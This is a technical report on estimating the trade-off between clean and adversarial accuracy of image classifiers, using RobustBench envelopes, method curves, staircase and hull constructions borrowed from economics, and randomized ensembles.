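# Estimating the accuracy-robustness frontier from separately trained defences

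## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the meanings of "frontier"

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often make a trained classifier misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to see. Researchers have developed many defences against such changes, but defended classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than undefended ones do. Anyone choosing a defence therefore needs to know how much accuracy on ordinary pictures they must give up for a given amount of robustness. The common way to answer this is to plot each available model as a point, with accuracy on ordinary pictures along one axis and accuracy under attack along the other, and to draw a line around the outer edge of the points. This line is usually called the "frontier", but the word is also used for three other things.

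The average accuracy loss across defended models would be a poor estimate of the frontier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models with undefended ones. Of these, 98 resist the same type of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They average 87.49% accuracy on ordinary test images and 53.44% under attack, while the best undefended model classifies 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. The average loss on ordinary images is therefore 12 points, or about 7.6 when each model is compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture. But the most robust of the 98 models scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack, well above the average on both measures. Someone choosing a model could ignore most of the collection, but the average loss still includes the models that nobody should choose.

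### Accuracy with and without an attacker

In this section, x is an image, represented as a list of pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, y is its correct class, and f(x) is the class that the classifier picks. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image x + δ that lies within a distance ε of a correctly classified image x and that the classifier puts in a different class. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget.

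An attack budget limits the size of a perturbation, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 steps, or a hundred values by 25 steps each.

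Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget. For n test images,

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is taken over the perturbations δ available to the attacker, so an image counts as correct only if no allowed perturbation causes an error. With ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, and it never rises as ε grows.

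Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack, which is a search for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. A successful attack proves that the image is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded, so accuracy under attack can only overstate robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some radius changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, can only understate robust accuracy.

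Most of the robust accuracies in this literature come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient of a loss function and adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as a definitive evaluation.

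### Two families of defence

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of error, small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

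The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it has left the allowed region, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, and the two alternate until training ends. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but when they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient-based searches seldom miss a much higher loss. The developer chooses the training budget ε, which need not equal the budget used in testing.

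Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how it answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, and return the class that f picks most often. Suppose f picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

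$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64; if p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, it is 1.16. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them from samples, takes a cautious bound on each, and delivers a certificate that holds with high probability.

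The noise level σ controls the trade-off. For fixed probabilities, the certified radius is proportional to σ, but heavier noise makes the base classifier's votes less reliable. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. With σ = 1.00, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 is practically impossible, because in the two-class case the top class would need a probability of Φ(12), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

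Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined the two families in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They trained the base network against attacks on its smoothed version, which raised the ImageNet figure from 49% to 56%.

### When one model beats another

When models are compared on two accuracies, often neither is better overall. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both accuracies and strictly better on at least one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports results for three models, all using ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ test budget of 8/255. Plain adversarial training reached 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy. TRADES, a variant with a different loss function, reached 81.92% and 41.50% at one of its settings. MART, another variant,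 reached 80.92% and 44.85%. Plain adversarial training dominates TRADES because it is higher on both accuracies. It does not dominate MART, which has 3.15 points less clean accuracy but 1.75 points more robust accuracy. MART does not dominate TRADES either, because its clean accuracy is one point lower. Among these three models, plain adversarial training and MART form the frontier because no other model dominates them.

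The clause "strictly better on at least one" is easy to forget. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) define dominance with only two "at least as good" conditions, and the frontier as all settings that no setting dominates. Read literally, these definitions make every setting dominate itself, so the frontier is empty. They obviously mean the usual definition, as their plots show.

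### Four objects with one name

The simplest of the four is the operating point of one trained model, which is its pair of clean and robust accuracy for fixed weights, fixed settings and a stated budget. A model with a setting that the user can change after training has several operating points, and both accuracies in a pair must come from the same setting. Hou and Liu built a network that receives the expected budget as an extra input. It scored 93.85% on clean images with the input for "no attack", and 45.16% at 8/255 with the input for 8/255. Because the input changed, these two accuracies don't form an operating point, although as a pair they would dominate every adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Hou and Liu's comparison of training budgets.

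A method curve is the set of pairs that one defence reaches when its own trade-off setting varies and all else stays fixed. Hou and Liu trained the same ResNet-18 five times, changing only the training budget, and tested every copy at 8/255 with twenty steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 0.00 |
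| 1/255 | 93.09 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |

No row dominates another. Clean accuracy falls much faster at the robust end of the curve. The first 20.5 points of robust accuracy lower clean accuracy by 2 points, about a tenth of a point each, while the last 6.5 lower it by 4.4, or roughly two thirds of a point each. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the right-hand column is probably somewhat too high.

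Each row of that table required a new training run, but some method curves can be traced with a single trained network. Zimmer and colleagues add noise to an image only when the network's confidence is below a threshold. For one noise level on CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.8 without retraining raised clean accuracy from 82% to 94% and cut robust accuracy from 71% to 59%. Their attackers can only query the model, and each robust figure is based on 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Zimmer and colleagues use "Pareto frontier" to mean the undominated part of such a curve or surface, traced by varying a defence's own parameters.

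The envelope of a collection looks the same when plotted, but it is the outer boundary through the best measured models, regardless of who trained them or how. In an early example, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured how large a perturbation an attack needed to fool each of 18 well-known, undefended ImageNet classifiers. Six lay on what they called the accuracy-robustness Pareto frontier, ranging from AlexNet (2012), the least accurate and most robust of the six, to NASNet (2017), the most accurate and least robust. They fitted a smooth curve through the six and suggested that designers of new networks compare their models with it. No single setting can be adjusted to turn AlexNet into NASNet, because the two differ in architecture, size and five years of accumulated technique. The fitted curve between them also passes through accuracies that no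 one had trained a model to reach.

The word "envelope" has a second use. Salman and colleagues plot "upper envelopes" of certified accuracy over all their experiments, with perturbation radius instead of clean accuracy on the horizontal axis. They choose the best model separately at each radius.

The best-possible frontier is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could have at each level of clean accuracy, for a given data distribution and budget:

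$$F_\varepsilon(a)=\sup\left\{\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)\;:\;\mathrm{CA}(f)\ge a\right\}.$$

Both accuracies here are averages over the whole distribution. The definition would be useless if they were averages over a finite test set, because a lookup table that memorised the test images and gave each image's label to anything near it would score 100% on both, as long as no two images of different classes were too close together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this frontier slopes downwards for some distributions. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so nobody can compute the frontier for photographs.

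In a simple enough problem one can, and then it is possible to watch a method curve fall short of it. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a model that predicts a number from Gaussian inputs by a weighted sum. Performance is now an error, so lower is better. Because they specified the distribution themselves, they could write down the expected error of any such model with and without an attacker, and they found the best pairs by minimising

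$$\lambda\cdot(\text{error on clean inputs})+(\text{error on attacked inputs})$$

for every weight λ ≥ 0. The solution is the true vector of coefficients, shrunk towards zero. An attacker with budget ε can shift a prediction by ε times the length of the coefficient vector, so smaller coefficients offer less leverage, at the cost of some accuracy on clean inputs.

They then calculated what adversarial training achieves on the same problem when the training budget varies and the test budget stays at 0.5. With limited data, the resulting curve is worse than the best-possible one. It moves closer as the number of training examples per parameter grows, and Javanmard and colleagues proved that the two curves coincide in the limit. Adversarial training therefore has a different curve for each amount of data, even though the distribution and the best-possible frontier stay the same.

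Extra data can push a method curve or an envelope outward, but it cannot move the best-possible frontier, which depends only on the distribution and the budget. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) is therefore imprecise when it credits extra unlabelled data with pushing "the trade-off frontier outward". *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls an inherent trade-off one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, and later mentions theoretical work doubting that robustness must reduce accuracy. These two remarks conflict only if they concern the same curve, because a method can have a substantial trade-off on a problem where some unknown classifier has none.

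The four objects also differ in how anyone comes to know them:

| Object | What varies along it | How one knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point of one model | Nothing | Measured directly, within the limits of the attack and the test set |
| Method curve | One setting of one defence | Measured at the settings tried, inferred between them |
| Envelope of a collection | Potentially everything about the models | Computed from measured points; any line between them is inferred |
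| Best-possible frontier | The classifier, without restriction | Derived if the distribution is known, otherwise only inferred |

Leaderboards and survey plots mostly show the envelope. But a developer tuning one defence needs its method curve, and a theorist studying limits needs the best-possible frontier. The rest of this report covers when the envelope can be used in place of the other two.

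## How an envelope is built from a collection of models

Building an envelope takes five steps:

1. Collect trained models.
2. Fix one perturbation budget and one attack for all of them.
3. Measure each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under that attack.
4. Delete every dominated model.
5. Connect the points that remain.

For published models, a leaderboard has usually done the first three steps already. An envelope built from it can include only models that meet the leaderboard's admission rules.

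### RobustBench as a collection

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench as an open-ended collection. A new entry needs a public paper and, normally, the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack on the model themselves. Each leaderboard has a single budget. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks, and on ImageNet it is 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure, in a column for the best known robust accuracy.

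RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers with zero gradients, classifiers whose answers involve chance, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. These exclusions are sensible for a leaderboard, but they remove whole families of defence from any envelope built from it. Randomized smoothing relies on random noise, so no smoothed classifier can be a corner of a RobustBench envelope, however well it performs. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard, its best entries were all variants of adversarial training with PGD.

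The 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 board for ℓ∞ attacks date from 2018 to 2024, according to Bunzel. The board also lists one undefended network for comparison.

### Deleting the dominated models

Sorting the models is quicker than comparing every pair. The procedure sorts them by clean accuracy, highest first, and puts the more robust model first when two tie. It then goes down the list, keeping each model whose robust accuracy beats the highest so far and deleting the rest.

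This works because a model can only dominate another if its clean accuracy is at least as high, and all such models come earlier in the list. If one of them is also at least as robust, the running maximum reveals it. (Of two models with identical accuracies, the rule keeps only one, but the envelope is the same either way.)

Here is the procedure on eight entries from RobustBench, with the best known robust accuracy of each:

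| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Highest robust accuracy above it in the list (%) | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | none | yes |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 68.06 | yes |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 69.71 | no |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73 | 64.20 | 69.71 | no |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 69.71 | yes |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 73.10 | 73.71 | no |
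| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 73.71 | no |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 | 73.71 | no |

Three models remain: Adaptive Smoothing and MixedNUTS, which each combine several networks, and WideResNet-94-16, a single large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Running the procedure on all 99 rows of the board leaves the same three, so the other 95 defended models do not affect the envelope. Bunzel credits the MeanSparse model with 75.28%, its AutoAttack figure. That would put the model on the envelope, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%.

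A model's leaderboard rank is a poor predictor of whether it is on the envelope. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, and the three corners rank first, sixth and eighth. The models ranked second to fifth all have lower clean and robust accuracy than WideResNet-94-16. Adaptive Smoothing is a corner only because its clean accuracy is 0.04 percentage points higher than that of MixedNUTS, a difference of four images in a test set of 10,000.

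If the measurements stay fixed, adding models to a collection can move the envelope outward but never inward. The model that led the leaderboard in 2021 has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, and all three models at the corners of today's envelope dominate it.

The ends of the envelope depend on which models the collectors included. The model with the highest clean accuracy is always a corner unless another model ties with it, because no model with lower clean accuracy can dominate it. RobustBench's only undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy, lower than that of two defended models, so on this leaderboard it looks as if giving up all robustness gains no clean accuracy. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, and adding it would create a fourth corner, more than four points beyond the current end.

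### Staircase, hull and fitted curve

The undominated models are isolated points, and researchers connect them in different ways.

A staircase is the most cautious. For a required clean accuracy a, it gives the robust accuracy of the most robust model that meets the requirement. If model i has clean accuracy cᵢ and robust accuracy rᵢ, the staircase is

$$S(a)=\max\{\,r_i : c_i\ge a\,\}.$$

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, S(94) is 69.71%, because MixedNUTS is the most robust model with at least 94% clean accuracy. The staircase stays at that height until the clean-accuracy requirement falls to 93.68%, where WideResNet-94-16 qualifies and S rises to 73.71%.

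A convex hull joins corners with straight lines, and skips any corner that lies below the line between two others. Its height is the best weighted average of models that meets the requirement:

$$H(a)=\max_{\gamma}\Big\{\sum_i\gamma_i r_i \;:\; \sum_i\gamma_i c_i\ge a,\;\; \sum_i\gamma_i=1,\;\; \gamma_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

At a = 94, the best average puts about 79% of the weight on WideResNet-94-16 and the rest on MixedNUTS, so H(94) is 72.86%. This is 3.15 points higher than the staircase built from the same three models.

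How much this matters depends on the gaps between the corners. RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, also has three undominated models. It lists their clean and robust accuracies as 85.21% and 38.72%, 83.08% and 41.80%, and 75.22% and 42.66%. At a required clean accuracy of 80%, the staircase gives a robust accuracy of 41.80% and the hull gives 42.14%, only 0.34 percentage points higher.

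Adding the undefended model with 99.5% clean accuracy would create a large gap between the staircase and the hull on CIFAR-10. Suppose its robust accuracy is zero, like that of the undefended network on the leaderboard. At 97% clean accuracy, the staircase would then give 0% robust accuracy and the hull about 40%. Adaptive Smoothing would also drop off the hull, because it lies about a point below the line from the undefended model to MixedNUTS. It would still be a corner of the staircase, because no single model dominates it.

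Many plots join neighbouring undominated points with straight lines. The resulting line is the hull if it bends outward at every corner, as it does on both boards. Otherwise it lies between the staircase and the hull.

A fitted curve is a smooth formula that someone chooses in advance and adjusts to pass near the corners. Unlike the staircase and the hull, it can run above some measured points and below others, and it continues past the last model at either end.

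### The same constructions in economics

Economists worked out the assumptions behind the staircase and the hull decades before anyone drew them for classifiers. They used the best firms in a sample to estimate how much a firm could produce from given resources. Deprins, Simar and Tulkens (1984), in *Measuring labor-efficiency in post offices*, compared three methods on data from Belgian post offices: fitting a standard production formula, taking the convex hull of the data, and using a new method that assumed only that inputs and outputs are disposable. These correspond to the fitted curve, the hull and the staircase.

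The staircase is now known as the free disposal hull. In *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010) write it as the highest output among all firms that use no more than a given input, and describe it as the lowest rising step function that lies on or above every data point. For classifiers, if clean error (100% minus clean accuracy) is the input and robust accuracy is the output, the formula is identical to S(a).

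Free disposability means that if a firm can make some output from some input, it can also make less output from more input. Simar and Wilson (2013) note in *Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models* that wasting resources is always possible, even if it makes no economic sense. For classifiers the assumption is nearly harmless, because one can always make a model worse. It fails only where it would make robust accuracy exceed clean accuracy. For example, the staircase has a height of 73.71% at a = 50, but a model with 50% clean accuracy can't have 73.71% robust accuracy. This doesn't matter as long as a is the minimum clean accuracy required, because someone who needs at least 50% can use WideResNet-94-16, which exceeds that.

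The hull used in data envelopment analysis, which Farrell introduced in 1957, adds the assumption that the attainable set is convex, meaning that if two combinations of input and output are attainable, so is every weighted average of them. A firm can often achieve such an average by running its plant one way for part of the year and another way for the rest. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025), a description of a software package for such analyses, notes that the free disposal hull (the staircase) is the same model with every weight restricted to 0 or 1. Because the weights must add up to 1, a single real firm or classifier then gets all the weight.

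Both methods also assume error-free measurement. Simar and Wilson state this as the assumption that every observed point belongs to the attainable set with probability one, which rules out noise. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) calls the inability to account for error or uncertainty the downside of data envelopment analysis. A single overstated point becomes a corner of the running maximum and hides the correctly measured points behind it, whereas in an average, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Daouia and colleagues describe the free disposal hull as very sensitive to extreme observations.

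They also study a less fragile version that replaces the maximum with a high quantile, so that a few points may lie above the line. Its simplest form takes the second-best output at each input level, which here means the second-highest robust accuracy among models that meet a required clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 board, this lowers the envelope only from 73.71% to 73.10% at a required clean accuracy of 93.6%. At 93.68%, the MeanSparse model no longer qualifies, and the second-best figure is 69.71%. The part of the envelope above 73% therefore depends on two closely related models, the WideResNet-94-16 and its modification, MeanSparse, and between 93.60% and 93.68% clean accuracy it depends on the WideResNet-94-16 alone.

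### The 2018 curve through undefended networks

In 2018, when few defended ImageNet models existed, Su and colleagues compared 18 undefended networks from seven architecture families. They wanted to know whether the steady rise in accuracy since 2012 had made networks easier to attack.

Su and colleagues attacked each network on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, leaving out those it already misclassified. For each remaining image, they picked a wrong class at random and looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network choose it. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they used an iterative gradient attack much like PGD and adjusted its budget by binary search. The attack succeeded almost every time, so success rates couldn't separate the networks. They instead compared the sizes of the perturbations, which they call distortion, with higher distortion meaning a more robust network.

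They then took the six networks on the frontier and fitted

$$\text{distortion}=\left[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{acc})+6.2\,\right]\times 10^{-2},$$

where acc is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct. The table gives the height of this curve at each network's accuracy, which need not equal the distortion that they measured:

| Network | Year | Accuracy (%) | Distortion on the fitted curve |
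|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.9 | 0.038 |
| VGG 19 | 2014 | 71.1 | 0.026 |
| VGG 16 | 2014 | 71.5 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 77.8 | 0.018 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 80.4 | 0.015 |
| NASNet | 2017 | 82.7 | 0.011 |

According to the formula, each halving of the error rate lowers the distortion by about 0.02, which is more than half the value the curve gives for AlexNet. Su and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern for ℓ2 distortion and for a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The pattern also held when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, so it isn't just a result of testing the networks on different images.

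The pattern therefore seems real for these networks, but the curve is little evidence about accuracies where the frontier has no network. It runs smoothly from AlexNet at 56.9% to VGG 19 at 71.1%, yet all the networks in the collection between those accuracies are off the frontier. One is a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy, which Su and colleagues identify as among the most vulnerable of the 18. The formula also fails at high accuracy, because it gives zero distortion at about 88.2% and impossible negative values above that. By 2022 the best undefended ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison had reached 91.0%.

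The slope is also easy to misread, because the six networks come from five families and moving along the curve mostly means replacing one architecture with another. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, Su and colleagues found that deeper networks had slightly higher ℓ∞ distortion. The three ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, have accuracies of 75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8%, so the deeper ones were both more accurate and a little more robust. On the fitted curve, however, distortion falls from 0.021 to 0.018 as accuracy rises from 75.6% to 77.8%. A designer who used the curve to predict how adding layers to a ResNet affects its robustness would get the direction wrong. The effect of depth was small, and each family had only a few members, but even if depth had no effect, the slope within a family would differ from the slope across families. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture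 matters more for robustness than size does.

The curve also can't be read as a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because distortion isn't measured at a fixed budget and leaves out the images that a network gets wrong without an attack. Those images count against robust accuracy. AlexNet misclassifies 43% of ordinary images, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 57% at any budget, however high its distortion is on the others. At a small enough budget, NASNet would have higher robust accuracy than AlexNet, which would no longer be on the frontier.

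### The envelope as a menu

Each corner of an envelope is a real network with two measured accuracies, so someone who is free to deploy any model in the collection can choose among the corners. Croce and colleagues offer many of RobustBench's models for download. On these two measures, MixedNUTS is the best model on the board for a user who needs at least 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and WideResNet-94-16 is the best for one who can accept 93.5%. Different groups trained the two models with different methods, but that doesn't matter to a user who is only choosing which one to deploy.

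A user without a fixed requirement can choose by expected accuracy. If attackers perturb a share p of the inputs, a model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r classifies at least (1 − p)c + pr of inputs correctly on average, as long as the attacks stay within the perturbation budget. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Adaptive Smoothing has the highest value when p is below about 2%, MixedNUTS between 2% and 27%, and WideResNet-94-16 above that. On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked model is the best choice only if p exceeds 90%, because it gives up almost 8 points of clean accuracy for less than one point of robust accuracy.

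The hull is useful even if nobody can build the averages along its edges, because a model below it never has the highest expected accuracy, whatever the value of p. If the CIFAR-10 collection included the undefended model with 99.5% clean accuracy and no robustness, that model would have the highest expected accuracy whenever p was below about 6%. With that model included, Adaptive Smoothing would not be the best choice at any p, although no single model dominates it.

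Developers also use envelopes to judge new defences. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced a form of adversarial training based on a measure of how similar two images look. On both CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at least one of the resulting models surpassed the frontier of models with ordinary adversarial training, with higher clean and robust accuracy. This is a fair use of an envelope, since the claim is only that the new models improve the available trade-offs. A new model can also do this without dominating any existing one, by filling a gap between two corners of the envelope.

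Using the envelope as a menu of models requires sound measurements, because a model with an overstated robust accuracy can displace a better one. Other uses also require assumptions about the models. Reading a value between two corners assumes that someone could build a model with that combination of accuracy and robustness. Treating a curve as the performance of one system assumes that the same model produced the results at every perturbation size and on every image. Crediting the differences between corners to the defences assumes that the models had comparable training data, architectures and tuning.

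## Whether the gaps between two models can be filled

A line between two corners of an envelope passes through pairs of accuracies that nobody has measured. Whether a developer can reach them depends on how the developer may combine the two models. A system that chooses between the models at random can reach every point on the line, and sometimes points slightly beyond it. A deterministic system, which always gives the same answer to the same image, is not guaranteed to reach the line, although some deterministic combinations do far better.

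### Choosing at random

Suppose a system has two models, A and B, and for each image runs A with probability p and B otherwise. The attacker knows both models and p, but has to choose the perturbation before the system draws a model. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) call such a system a randomized ensemble and define its accuracy as an expected value over the draws.

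Without an attacker, the expected accuracy is simply the weighted average of the two clean accuracies. With an attacker, consider one test image xᵢ. Let aᵢ(δ) be 1 if A classifies xᵢ + δ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and define bᵢ(δ) in the same way for B. The chance of a correct answer is p·aᵢ(δ) + (1 − p)·bᵢ(δ), and the attacker picks the δ that makes this smallest. Whatever δ the attacker picks, aᵢ(δ) is at least its own minimum and bᵢ(δ) is at least its own minimum, so

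$$\min_{\delta}\big[\,p\,a_i(\delta)+(1-p)\,b_i(\delta)\,\big]\;\ge\;p\,\min_{\delta}a_i(\delta)+(1-p)\,\min_{\delta}b_i(\delta).$$

Averaging over all test images gives

$$\mathrm{RA}(\text{mixture})\;\ge\;p\,\mathrm{RA}(A)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{RA}(B).$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker can use a separate perturbation for each model, but on the left they must use the same one against both. The proof doesn't depend on how the models work or how the budget is defined, and Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a more general version for any number of models.

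If the attacker sees the draw first, the two sides are equal, because the attacker can then use the perturbation made for the model that is about to run. So an attacker who can predict the system's random numbers can push the mixture down to the line, but not below it.

Suppose again that the undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, has zero robust accuracy. If a system picks at random, with equal probability, between this model and WideResNet-94-16, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, its expected clean accuracy is (99.5 + 93.68)/2 = 96.59%. Its expected robust accuracy is at least 73.71/2, or about 36.86%. It can't be above 50%, because an attacker who always targets the undefended model succeeds whenever the system picks that model.

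Robust accuracy depends on which model the undefended one is mixed with. Running MixedNUTS about 67.5% of the time and the same undefended model otherwise gives the same clean accuracy and at least 47% robust accuracy. The best lines between pairs of models form the collection's convex hull, so random mixing can reach every point on it. However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the accuracy measurements of the two models being mixed.

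### When the mixture beats the average

The mixture is above the line only because of images on which the attacker can fool A and can fool B, but not with the same perturbation. Call the share of such images q. (An image that a model gets wrong without any attack counts as one on which the attacker can fool it.) On these images, the attacker has to give up on one of the models and will aim at the one that the system runs more often. The system then still answers correctly with the smaller of the two probabilities. On every other image, one perturbation does as much damage as two would. Therefore

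$$\mathrm{RA}(\text{mixture})=p\,\mathrm{RA}(A)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{RA}(B)+q\cdot\min(p,\,1-p).$$

This follows from Dbouk and Shanbhag's division of images into five kinds, which they used to determine when mixing two models improves robustness. The mixture has higher robust accuracy than both members exactly when q is larger than the difference between their robust accuracies, and in that case p = 1/2 gives the highest robust accuracy. In the example above, the difference is 73.71 points and q can't exceed 26.29%, the share of images on which WideResNet-94-16 fails under attack. No mixture of those two models is therefore more robust than WideResNet-94-16 alone. Someone who also wants clean accuracy may well prefer a different p.

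In practice q tends to be small, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. The networks' robust accuracies at 8/255 ranged from 48.23% to 48.83%, with an average of 48.62%. The mixture reached 51.43%, a gain of almost three points over the average, with the same compute at inference as one network. In theory the gain could be much larger, with the mixture reaching about 87%, if the four networks failed on nearly the same images and no perturbation fooled more than one of them.

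Training the members to complement each other helps somewhat. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble so far. The later members were less robust than the first, with the fourth at 43.09% robust accuracy, but the mixture reached 52.13%, about six points above the members' average. The mixture's clean accuracy was 83.54%, compared with 80.96% for the first network alone.

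### A gain that disappeared

These numbers deserve some trust because they come from an attack designed for randomized ensembles, unlike an earlier result from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020). In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, they argued that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that does better. They also built such classifiers and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

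Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, repeated the construction with several architectures. They used ordinary adversarial training for the first network and trained the second on adversarial examples made for the first. With ResNet-20, the adapted PGD attack left the ensemble with 61.10% accuracy. Their new attack, ARC, left it with 40.71%, less than the first network's 45.66% on its own. The same thing happened with all five architectures they tried on CIFAR-10.

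PGD failed because it follows the gradient of the average loss. Suppose one perturbation would fool A and a quite different one would fool B. The average gradient points somewhere between them, and a step in that direction may fool neither. ARC instead goes through the models one at a time, looks for the nearest decision boundary of each, and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's accuracy.

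The formula for the mixture could have exposed the problem without a new attack. The ensemble ran its first network about 90% of the time, and according to Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, the second network had no robust accuracy at all. The line is then at 0.9 × 45.66, or about 41.1%. The surplus can't exceed a tenth of the 54.34% of images on which the first network fails, so the ensemble's robust accuracy could have been at most about 46.5%. A measurement of 61.10% was impossible. ARC's 40.71% is almost exactly on the line, which suggests that this ensemble gained next to nothing from randomness. (It is slightly below, but the weight of 0.9 is approximate and the 45.66% came from PGD, which may overstate it.)

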